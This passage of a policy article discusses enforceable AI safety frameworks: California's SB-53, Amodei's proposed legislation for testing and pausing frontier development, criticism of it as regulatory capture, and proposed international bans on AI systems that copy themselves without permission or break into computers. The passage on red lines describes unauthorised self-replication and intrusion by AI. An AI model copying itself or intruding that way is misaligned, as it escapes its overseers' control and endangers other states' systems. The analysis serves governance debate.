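Legislators have started to make these documents enforceable. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law could also encourage companies to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking their own promises. A minimum standard written by the legislature would reduce that incentive.

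### Amodei's proposed legislation

In November 2026 Amodei proposed such a standard in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his outline for US legislation, the companies with the most advanced models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could stop a training run it judged too dangerous. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

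The outline addresses several weaknesses in the voluntary promises. A company could not delete a statute, evaluators inside the laboratory could see breaches that outsiders cannot, and a company loses less by waiting if its competitors must wait too. But the outline does not bind developers abroad, so companies would lose more by obeying it if a foreign rival came close to catching up. Its effect would also depend heavily on who defines a "much stronger" model, since a company in a hurry would have a strong incentive to call its new model a modest improvement.

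Most of this is regulation rather than a red line. The wait is a short moratorium, and officials would decide whether to stop a training run. Hegseth used a law on supply chain risk to punish a company over a contract dispute, and two courts disagreed about whether he could. A power to block training would need narrow grounds and quick review by a judge, or an administration could use it against a supplier it disliked and waive it for one it needed. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objects to the companies' influence instead. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would write rules that suit themselves.

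### International red lines on AI systems

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* proposes a limit on systems that copy themselves without permission, which has much in common with the laser ban. No company or army is known to need such a system for its work, and one state's uncontrolled software could spread to every other state, so rivals have a reason to want each other to hold back. The limit also requires refraining from an action rather than taking one. But a copy running on a rented server causes no injury that a doctor could measure, so inspectors would need access to companies' records and computers, and a definition that separates forbidden copies from the ordinary ones engineers make every day.

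A ban on AI systems that break into computers would be much harder to keep. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want that ability, and even Anthropic's terms for its national security customers allowed offensive cyber operations. Governments could agree to forbid only break-ins that nobody ordered without giving up much. But they would then have to investigate whether an intrusion was ordered, and the suspected state would hold most of the evidence.
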